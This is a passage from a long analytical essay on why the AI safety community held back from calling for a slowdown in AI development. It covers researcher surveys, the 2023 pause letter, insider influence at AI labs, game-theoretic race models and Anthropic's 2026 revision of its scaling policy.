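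Grace's point about the word is fair, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's prediction. He claimed that researchers would despise safety people, not that safety people owed them silence, and people can despise someone who has done them no wrong. Someone deciding whether to speak up faces the same harm whether or not the punishment is deserved. The moral argument matters more for people who held back out of loyalty, and there were probably many of them, since safety researchers and capabilities researchers were friends.

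Grace acknowledged that the case would be more complicated if AI researchers were confident that their work was safe and she merely disagreed with them. She thought surveys ruled this out, because about half of the researchers surveyed were more pessimistic than she was.

### Leaving the advocacy to outsiders

Grace also replied that a slowdown campaign could betray the alliance only if the safety community ran it. Many people outside the community also have an interest in not being killed by AI, and some of them could advocate for a slowdown. She blamed the oversight on careless use of the word "we". People asked what "we" should do, took "we" to mean the safety community or the United States, found that this group had no good options, and gave up on a slowdown without asking whether someone else had better ones.

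A LessWrong user who posted about postponing AGI in 2020 had made a similar suggestion in reply to Daniel Kokotajlo. It is probably the best answer to the alienation argument, because an outside group could campaign without losing friends in the laboratories, even if everything the argument claims about researchers is true.

In practice the separation would have been hard to keep up. Before 2022, the people who knew the case for AI risk well enough to argue it publicly were nearly all in the community or had learned it there, and a new group would probably have asked the community's usual funders for money. Researchers also did not always distinguish between the different kinds of worried people. The Luddite Award went to alarmists in general, including Musk and Hawking, who were not safety researchers. AI researchers annoyed by an outside campaign could easily have blamed the safety researchers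 at their own lab. Still, this argument is about how much of the harm would have reached the community, and it hardly justifies a complete lack of interest in whether outsiders might try.

### What researchers said in surveys

Most of these disagreements depend on what AI researchers thought. In 2016, the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, put questions about the future of AI to people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The first two surveys came before ChatGPT.

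| Survey | Authors invited | Replies (response rate) | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences, 2015 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Two conferences, 2021 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 70% |

AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 it also asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for one wording and 10% for another that mentioned human inability to control advanced AI. Grace's figure of 5–10% for the median researcher comes from these two results.

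The 2016 results matter most here because they date from the months after the Luddite Award. The respondents did not fully agree with Ng. Almost half wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less. After reading a short argument by Stuart Russell that a highly capable system might pursue the wrong objective with disastrous results, about 70% called this at least a moderately important problem. But more than 60% thought that working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. This was a milder version of Ng's position, and a slowdown campaign would have had to contend with it.

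The same respondents were hopeful overall. Their median probabilities for the long-run outcome were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. A researcher with those beliefs can think both that AI might cause human extinction and that a delay would deprive the world of great benefits. Grace was right that many researchers shared the worry, but they could share it without wanting slower research.

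AI Impacts did not ask survey respondents about the speed of AI progress until 2023. It asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming a change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster".

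These answers don't fit either side's view very well. More than a third of the field favored slower AI in 2023, which makes it hard to see a request for a slowdown as an attack by outsiders on researchers as a group. But slightly more people were on the other side, and those who felt strongly on that side outnumbered those who strongly favored slower AI by three to one. The assumption about all projects also matters, because it removes the fear of losing to a competitor. A researcher might well give a different answer about a slowdown at their own company.

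In each of these years, more than three-quarters of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and people who already cared about the future of AI may have been more willing to answer. More importantly, none of these questions measures hostility. A researcher who prefers faster progress might think advocates of slowdown are mistaken but still be happy to work with them, or might refuse to work with them at all.

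The opinions of typical conference authors may also have mattered little. A commenter on Grace's essay thought that most AI companies and most of their employees did not take the risk very seriously. Even at the few companies with larger safety efforts, the commenter wrote, the average employee, weighted by power, was extremely keen to race ahead. On this view, the damage done by a campaign depended on how a small number of executives and senior researchers reacted, and we can't learn much about them from surveys of conference authors.

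### The pause letter and its reception

The Future of Life Institute finally tested this fear on 22 March 2023, when it published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose the pause if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

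Machine learning researchers split over the letter. Yoshua Bengio, one of three researchers who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, signed it, as did Stuart Russell and several researchers at DeepMind. Yann LeCun, another of the three and Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, saying that calling for a delay in research smacked of obscurantism. Ng called the proposed moratorium a terrible idea, and in April he and LeCun explained their opposition in a public online conversation. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Some AI ethics researchers also attacked the letter, for reasons that had little to do with loyalty to the industry.

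LeCun's remark is much what Byrnes had predicted, in more formal language. But LeCun and Ng had publicly dismissed AI risk for years, so the letter did not turn them into opponents. The alienation argument is about people whose goodwill the community could lose, so their behaviour is a better test. On 30 May, ten weeks after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio signed it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the award, who had not signed the pause letter because he thought a halt was unrealistic.

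The statement did not ask for a delay, and a different organisation had written it, so the lab leaders who signed it were not rewarding the people behind the pause letter. The worst version of the fear had predicted, roughly, that a prominent demand for a halt would make people like them unwilling to be associated with concern about AI risk, and their signatures show that it had not done so in their case.

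In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, members of the group whose contempt Byrnes expected, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They chose to sign and many of their colleagues did not, so the number is weak evidence of what the average employee thinks. But the letter does show that interest in the pace of AI development can come from inside the companies, and from more people than made up the whole AI safety field in 2022.

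None of this applies directly to 2016, because researchers who listened to calls for a pause in 2023 might have laughed at them seven years earlier. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he explained that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. A call for a pause in 2016 would have reached him while he still expected decades of safe research, and its supporters could not have pointed to any system that ordinary people had used and found unsettling.

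The later evidence suggests that calls for slowdown do not always offend researchers, but it doesn't show whether the years of restraint were a mistake. Some of the people who signed in 2023 may have been willing to listen because safety researchers had spent those years being good colleagues and asking for very little. Defenders of the advice not to call for bans yet could say that the pause letter came at about the right time. Critics who think the restraint was needless could reply that people were persuaded by the release of ChatGPT, and that a decade of tact had not made lab leaders any more willing to stop.

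## The wish to keep influence inside AI companies

Safety researchers had a reason to keep quiet about slowdown even if they did not care what the wider field thought. Only a few companies seemed likely to build AGI, and members of the safety community worked at them, had access to unreleased models and, at OpenAI, held a seat on the board. The community might have lost all of this if it had called for those companies to stop.

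The argument for protecting influence inside AI companies rests on three claims: that insiders can change what a company does when the decision matters most, that they would lose their place if they voiced opposition publicly, and that their work does not speed AI up by more than it makes AI safer. Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject the strategy because they think insiders mostly help to build more powerful systems.

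In 2022, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the safety community gained a lot from its alliance with AI companies. Many companies had safety teams that did good work, and they funded these teams well and let them study the latest models. He warned that the community might lose all this if it "declares war" on capabilities research.

Alexander also hoped that friendly companies would help slow AI development. He knew of a team asking the labs to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the labs were listening. Companies might also help draft regulation. Demis Hassabis had said he always imagined pausing as DeepMind got close to superintelligence, so that researchers could analyse its systems in minute detail. On this view, campaigning for a slowdown now could lose the goodwill needed for a pause later. But Hassabis was describing something he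 might do, and Alexander was unsure whether DeepMind's founding ideals still influenced it, because Google had been taking away its autonomy.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal, and in March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years for OpenAI's general work. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for.

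Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to industry organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It expected such organisations to be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making safety research respectable and shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near. It thought that if transformative AI was developed within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

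Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He did not list slower progress, but Open Philanthropy expected continued AI research to be good for society overall, so it had little reason to campaign for a slowdown. Its grant to OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that anyone suppressed a wish for one.

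In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss how much the money might speed up AI, although it acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work consisted of advancing the state of the art. The grant was large for OpenAI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of its costs.

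Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later answered critics of its grant to OpenAI on the Effective Altruism Forum. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit company sooner. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down and doubted it had sped it up. One critic replied that frontier research is unpredictable, so extra money buys extra attempts at a breakthrough. Moskovitz's account is plausible, but it depends on what other funders would have done, which outsiders can't check.

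The board seat's effect is even harder to judge. In early 2018 OpenAI listed four directors: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Sam Altman. By 2021 the board had nine members, so Karnofsky had a smaller share of the votes. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director changes, and that he was not sure what he could legally share. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but the public has very little evidence with which to answer that question.

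Some people suspected that OpenAI had gained more influence than it gave away. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the grant money did not matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, which he took to be Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The money probably did matter to OpenAI, which weakens his inference. But OpenAI could have valued the endorsement as well, and the backing of the field's main funder would have made it easier for a worried researcher to take a job there.

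### Safety teams and the founding of Anthropic

The safety teams are better evidence that the labs welcomed this kind of work. By the rough estimates above, DeepMind and OpenAI together probably employed more technical safety researchers in 2022 than the whole field had in 2017. Still, a company can value a safety team's research without letting it delay a product.

Some of that research also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. It addressed a real alignment problem, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money and attention to AI. Anyone who claims that safety staff did at least as much to make AI safer as to speed it up has to account for this case. They could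 argue that someone else would soon have found the method, or that a world with ChatGPT but without such training would be worse.

The founders of Anthropic, among them Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, complicate the insider argument. They had been among the best-placed safety-minded people at any lab before they left OpenAI, and they evidently thought they could do more elsewhere. But they started a company of their own to keep building advanced AI, rather than concluding that careful people should stop. Daniela Amodei said it would have the culture and governance to develop AI responsibly as it grew. In 2022 Alexander reported that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already become the kind of company it was supposed to improve on, and he thought it probably would eventually if it hadn't already.

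Karnofsky joined Anthropic himself in 2025 and explained the strategy more fully in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July. He thought a leading company could develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. If talented people preferred to work for responsible companies, the others would have to improve to recruit them. A company with powerful models could also study them and tell the world what it found. All of this requires the company to stay near the frontier, so its safety work depends on its work on more powerful AI.

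### Whether the community helped to start the race

Alexander thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. He was harsher in March 2023, when he recalled in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that people worried about alignment in the early 2010s had most wanted to avoid a race, and had hoped to let DeepMind proceed slowly and carefully. He said Elon Musk had ruined that plan by founding OpenAI. A commenter on Akash's Effective Altruism Forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* went further and said that "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the race.

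But the charge depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google and Facebook had large research groups and commercial reasons to build better AI regardless of what the safety community did. The charge is strongest against people who founded or financed new competitors, because those companies might never have existed without them, and weaker against researchers who joined safety teams at existing labs.

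The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) drew a similar distinction in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He did not think that question settled whether he should work there, because one person can do good at a company that does harm overall. This is a reasonable position for someone choosing a job, but it doesn't help a funder, whose money supports the whole company.

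*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a LessWrong post written after lab leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, argued against leaving capabilities research. If everybody worried about AI risk left, it argued, there would be fewer jobs in alignment, and the remaining researchers would have less access to computing power and advanced models. Governments would also be less likely to impose a pause, because they would find that hardly any leading AI researchers believed in the danger.

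One reply accepted many of these drawbacks but objected to a general rule for or against joining. It argued that someone who takes a job at OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what they are really working on, whether they are arguing for what they meant to argue for, and whether their colleagues are changing their views in ways they would not endorse. It considered these questions more useful than the general argument, which gives an insider no way to discover that the plan has failed.

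### Whether good intentions at the lab would help

Grace doubted that having well-meaning people in charge would help much. If a superhuman system will pursue unacceptable values whoever builds it, she wrote, its builders' feelings hardly matter, "so long as they still turn the machines on". She suspected that people commonly overrate having someone who shares their values do a job. But she admitted that the world is messier than this model, and that she would still give a lot to be involved.

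Grace's objection is strong against the idea that AI built by kind people will be kind, but weaker against the idea that an insider might keep the system switched off, insist on another month of tests or persuade the chief executive to wait. She herself guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown. So the value of insiders depends on whether they can get a company to give up or delay something it wants to do, and friendly relations and a well-funded safety team don't show that they can.

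There are a few signs of restraint. Nate Soares of MIRI thought DeepMind had promoted AGI heavily from about 2013 to 2016 and then deliberately stopped making it look so exciting, probably weakening its own position somewhat. But he was inferring DeepMind's motives from outside, and the change was in publicity.

### What insiders could say in public

The claim that people would lose their place if they voiced opposition was probably more true at some labs than others. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and had told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the threat. The agreements applied to people who were leaving, but current staff could infer from them how OpenAI might treat critics.

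Carlsmith's experience at Anthropic was very different. Before starting, he agreed to seek approval for writing about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. In the post announcing his move, he put the chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also supported the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people understood how to build it safely. Anthropic hired him despite these views, but he was already well known for them, and he expected some informal pressure on what he said.

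A company might also lose influence by asking for too much. Karnofsky believed that supporting a licensing system for AI would have badly damaged Anthropic's credibility without getting the system adopted.

Some people had reasons other than their employers to stay silent. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they worried about how their openness would affect others. The commenter would not name the speakers, and one person's memory of one event can't show how common such secrecy was.

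### Jobs, grants and friendships

Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest when it announced the 2017 grant to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates for a partnership, so OpenAI employees may have influenced that decision. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before publication.

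Safety staff depended on the labs for their salaries, and investors in Anthropic had money at stake. Open Philanthropy was funding OpenAI, so it had no financial need to please the lab. But FHI and MIRI depended on Open Philanthropy for funding, and its director sat on OpenAI's board, so their staff had an indirect reason to be careful about attacking OpenAI. This doesn't mean anyone pressured them.

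Karnofsky's personal stakes grew later. He left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the interviewer put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called concern about this "totally legitimate" and advised listeners to judge his arguments without trusting him.

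The insider argument could be true despite these conflicts of interest. Somebody who believes that careful people should work at the labs will probably try to get a job at one, so we would expect to find believers there even if a salary had never changed anyone's mind. The conflicts matter most when outsiders have to take an insider's word, as they often do with this argument because much of the evidence about what insiders achieved is confidential.

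In the comments on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected them when they argued for steps that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. A third mentioned an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts judgment more than shares do. That argument seems especially relevant to OpenAI's early years, when it was a non-profit and had no shares to give its staff.

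### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy and had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and two of the other directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

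The directors did not cite a dispute about safety as their reason, so the crisis is not evidence of what would have happened if they had tried to stop a dangerous system. But it showed that a majority of the board could not enforce its decision against the staff and the main investor. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors had no chance to influence the release that did the most to speed up competition.

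Safety staff also had trouble. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that insiders can change decisions when it matters, because these insiders had public promises, senior positions and a large team. But it is evidence about only one company, and Leike responded by joining another AI company, Anthropic.

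Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become less positive about unusual governance structures as a way to restrain AI companies. He had once been keen on them partly because few other options seemed solid to him. He also thought that safety-minded people who joined companies that "need me more" had generally come away disappointed. If he is right, insiders have the least influence at the companies where it would be most valuable. He suggested that eight or nine out of ten safety-minded people should join the most responsible company they could find, and the rest should join the others.

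Luke Muehlhauser, who moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy in 2015, has since argued in *lukeprog's quick takes* that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly, because a lack of political will is the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. He thought, though, that public argument could achieve only so much while the evidence remained unclear and AI had caused few deaths. A director or a safety researcher at a lab might still have reason to be discreet, but most people in the community held no such position.

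## The argument that careful developers would fall behind careless ones

Even someone with no job or friends at an AI lab could think that calling for a slowdown would backfire. Appeals for restraint work on people who already care about the danger, while everybody else carries on. If only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones will build AGI first. This is called the unilateral disarmament argument, after the worry about a country that gives up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

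### Who would respond to an appeal

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander imagined the AI safety community campaigning to shame AI companies, as climate activists shame oil companies. He argued that this would do the most damage to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders gave in, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if they took time and money, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

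Alexander said he had made up both dates. He added that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, and that thirty more years of alignment research might produce methods so good that even sceptics would use them. So the argument depends on how much delay the careful companies' withdrawal would cause, and nobody knew. The comparison also treats Facebook's date as fixed. Companies behind the leader learn from its papers and hire its former staff, so Facebook might take longer if OpenAI stopped. And a careful company with a four-year lead could spend three of those years on safety and still finish first. The argument is strongest against stopping altogether, or against slowing down with a lead of only a few months.

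People applied the same reasoning to individual researchers. One commenter on lc's post asked whether, if worried researchers left the leading labs, AGI would come from people at Meta who didn't care about alignment. Nobody could persuade the whole field to leave, and the most worried researchers would be the ones who left. lc answered that nobody would tell Iranian nuclear scientists to stay at work because they might restrain more radical colleagues, and doubted that worried researchers at DeepMind were restraining anyone if they put their names to its capabilities work. lc also hoped to reach people who were not yet worried, many of whom would keep their jobs out of inertia and could then push their employers towards alignment research. This is a good answer for worried researchers who do the same work as their colleagues, but a weaker one for members of a safety team.

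Regulation might avoid the problem, because a law can bind careless developers as well as careful ones. Alexander imagined rules that let only three big companies research AGI and made them do it slowly. As a libertarian he disliked the idea, but he was willing to accept it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that regulation would treat everyone alike. In comments on a draft of Grace's essay, he imagined a public campaign that led to limits on computing power for AGI companies. The limits might bind the companies that had safety teams and miss the ones that scoffed at AGI and existential risk and said they were just building powerful tools.

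Legislators could avoid some of this by limiting the computing power used to train any system, whatever its developer calls it. But Shah had reason to worry about imperfect rules, because a rule that misses the most careless projects could do more harm than no rule. Grace complained that people treat a regulation as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. That complaint is fair when the projects the regulation misses are much like the ones it stops.

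### A model of the race

Researchers at FHI had modeled such a race mathematically before 2015. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skip precautions to win. FHI released it as a technical report, and *AI and Society* published a journal version in 2016.

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins,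 and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win, where s is the level of safety. But the reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster when the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

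The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues provided the formulas but not the value of μ or the arithmetic.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
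|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous because teams can then judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning if it is careful. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second team, and a leader with a close rival drops most of its precautions. The race is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. If enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

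Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, and warns that secrecy about capabilities could make trust harder to build.

In this model, competition makes the winning team less careful, but no careless team overtakes a careful one, so the model does not support the unilateral disarmament argument. All the teams have the same values and the same enmity and differ only in skill, and the most capable team wins whenever teams know their own capability. If a randomly chosen team left the race, the chance of disaster would usually fall, because fewer teams would remain. Its departure could do harm if it was more careful than the rest, but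 the model contains no such team. The finding that more teams usually means more risk is also awkward for people who founded new labs for the sake of safety, unless they thought their lab would change how the others behaved.

### Grace's game with numbers

Grace doubted that AI developers were in an arms race. She first described a simple arms race in which two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player loses 1 point by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changed the game so that if either player built, everything would be destroyed and both would lose 10 points. In that game a player never does better by building, so having a rival is no reason to race.

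Few people are so pessimistic, so she also considered a version in which any building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If the world survives, a lone builder still takes 10 from the other player. The table gives the first player's expected payoff for any probability of destruction p, and for p = 50%.

| First player | Second player does not build | Second player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 9 − 20p (−1 at 50%) | −1 − 10p (−6 at 50%) |
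| Does not build | 0 | −10 |

A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether disaster strikes or the rival wins. At 50%, each player should build if the other builds and abstain if the other abstains.

Grace noted that building would always be the better choice if the risk was very low and never if it was very high, but she did not calculate the thresholds, which follow from her payoffs. If the other player abstains, building is better when 9 − 20p is above 0, or p is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better when −1 − 10p is above −10, or p is below 0.9. So building is always better below 0.45, each player should copy the other between 0.45 and 0.9, and building is never better above 0.9.

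Copying the other player is hard when neither can see what the other is doing. On the same payoffs, if the risk of destruction is 50%, a player does better to build when they think there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is building. That threshold rises to 50% when the risk is 60%, and to 80% when the risk is 75%. Both players would be best off if neither built, but at the lower risks a little suspicion is enough to start the race. Grace thought that doing nothing while talking to the other side was a good strategy in theory, but not against an opponent who was already racing by mistake.

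With these payoffs, the median answers of 20% and 30% in Bensinger's survey would put the players in an ordinary arms race. But Grace had made up the payoffs, and she pointed out that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If each player loses 100 instead of 10 from destruction, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, and copying the other player becomes the best policy for someone with a typical survey answer.

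The upper threshold stays at 90% even then, because once one player builds, the chance of destruction is p whatever the other does. If each project brought a separate risk of p, and destruction meant a loss of 100, joining a race would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 9%. Someone who accepts the disarmament argument would reject that change, arguing that only the first AGI matters and that a careful winner replaces a careless one. But then p should be lower when the careful player wins, and neither Grace's simple game nor the 2013 model has a careful player.

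### Safety work that helps the rival

Grace's friends made roughly this objection. They said that if the other side was going to build AI anyway, and had worse values or less interest in safety, even a small chance of surviving would be worth fighting for. Grace replied that their own side's safety research would also make the rival's AI safer. Her friends thought this research would help only somewhat, because the rival might not use it. Grace decided she needed to work through the argument in writing, and built a spreadsheet.

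In its first model, two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. A player's chance of building AGI first depends on its investment in capabilities relative to the other's. Each player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of its rival's. The players may also differ in how they would use a safe AGI, since one may be more likely to permanently lock in a foolish version of its values. In a second model, each player chooses a speed, and the amount of alignment work it does is taken as given.

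She described a case that seems to obviously favor racing. An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and handles success worse, with a 5% chance of turning a mediocre lock-in into something terrible and a 5% chance of spoiling the future even with an aligned AGI. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts a player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, and half of that player's safety work carries over to the rival.

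In her model the player should still put everything into safety. As a rough calculation, count utopia as 1, doom as 0 and a terrible lock-in as −1, and suppose that a rival halfway to full safety has an even chance of building an aligned AGI. The expected result is about 0.86 if both players race, and about 0.90 if one does only safety work and certainly loses. That player gives up a half chance of winning with an unsafe system, which would have been only slightly better than the rival winning with one, and in return makes the rival much safer.

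The result depends on how much of the safety work the rival can use. If it used none, the advantage would disappear and both choices would come to about 0.86. Other companies can easily adopt a published training method, but they gain little when one company spends six months testing its own system. So the model supports putting more people on safety research more strongly than it supports stopping and waiting, although both would count as slowdown under Grace's definition. She thought the models "probably aren't very good", and claimed only that it was far from obvious whether going faster or slower was better.

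### What the models leave out

Both Grace and Armstrong's group assumed that precautions slow development. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, *AI arms race*, one commenter expected teams to take some precautions just to make systems that work in the real world. If so, careful developers fall behind less than the models imply, at least on the kinds of safety that customers notice. The commenter also wanted to add a government regulator to the model. The regulator's absence is a serious omission for a debate about slowdown, because many supporters of slowdown want a regulator to stop the race and do not expect the players to do so themselves.

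Grace's game also leaves out a consideration that supports the pessimists. A commenter on her essay pointed out that developers decide whether to build a system slightly better than the last one, which usually turns out well and makes money, rather than deciding in one go whether to build the machine that might kill everyone. Nobody knows at which step the danger starts. Unless somebody can enforce a halt, 99 labs may agree that the next step is too risky and the hundredth can still take it. A well-informed player in Grace's game can see the risk and refuse, but in the commenter's version each player can be sensible about the overall danger and still underestimate it at the step where it starts.

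### Anthropic's change of policy

The argument became company policy in 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in September 2023, set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

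Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Alexander had made a similar argument in 2022, but now it came from one of the companies he had wanted to protect from shaming.

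Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy therefore rests on a prediction, and Anthropic did not claim that a careless rival had already passed it because of its restraint. The company now lists its unconditional commitments separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. In an appendix, it commits to following those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In the terms of Grace's game, Anthropic had promised to abstain and now promises to copy the other players. The contents page of the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists the appendix.

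Competition was one of several reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds in the old policy had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not use those tests to show that the models were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the planned safeguards may have been beyond any single company. RAND, a research organisation, described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" in a report.

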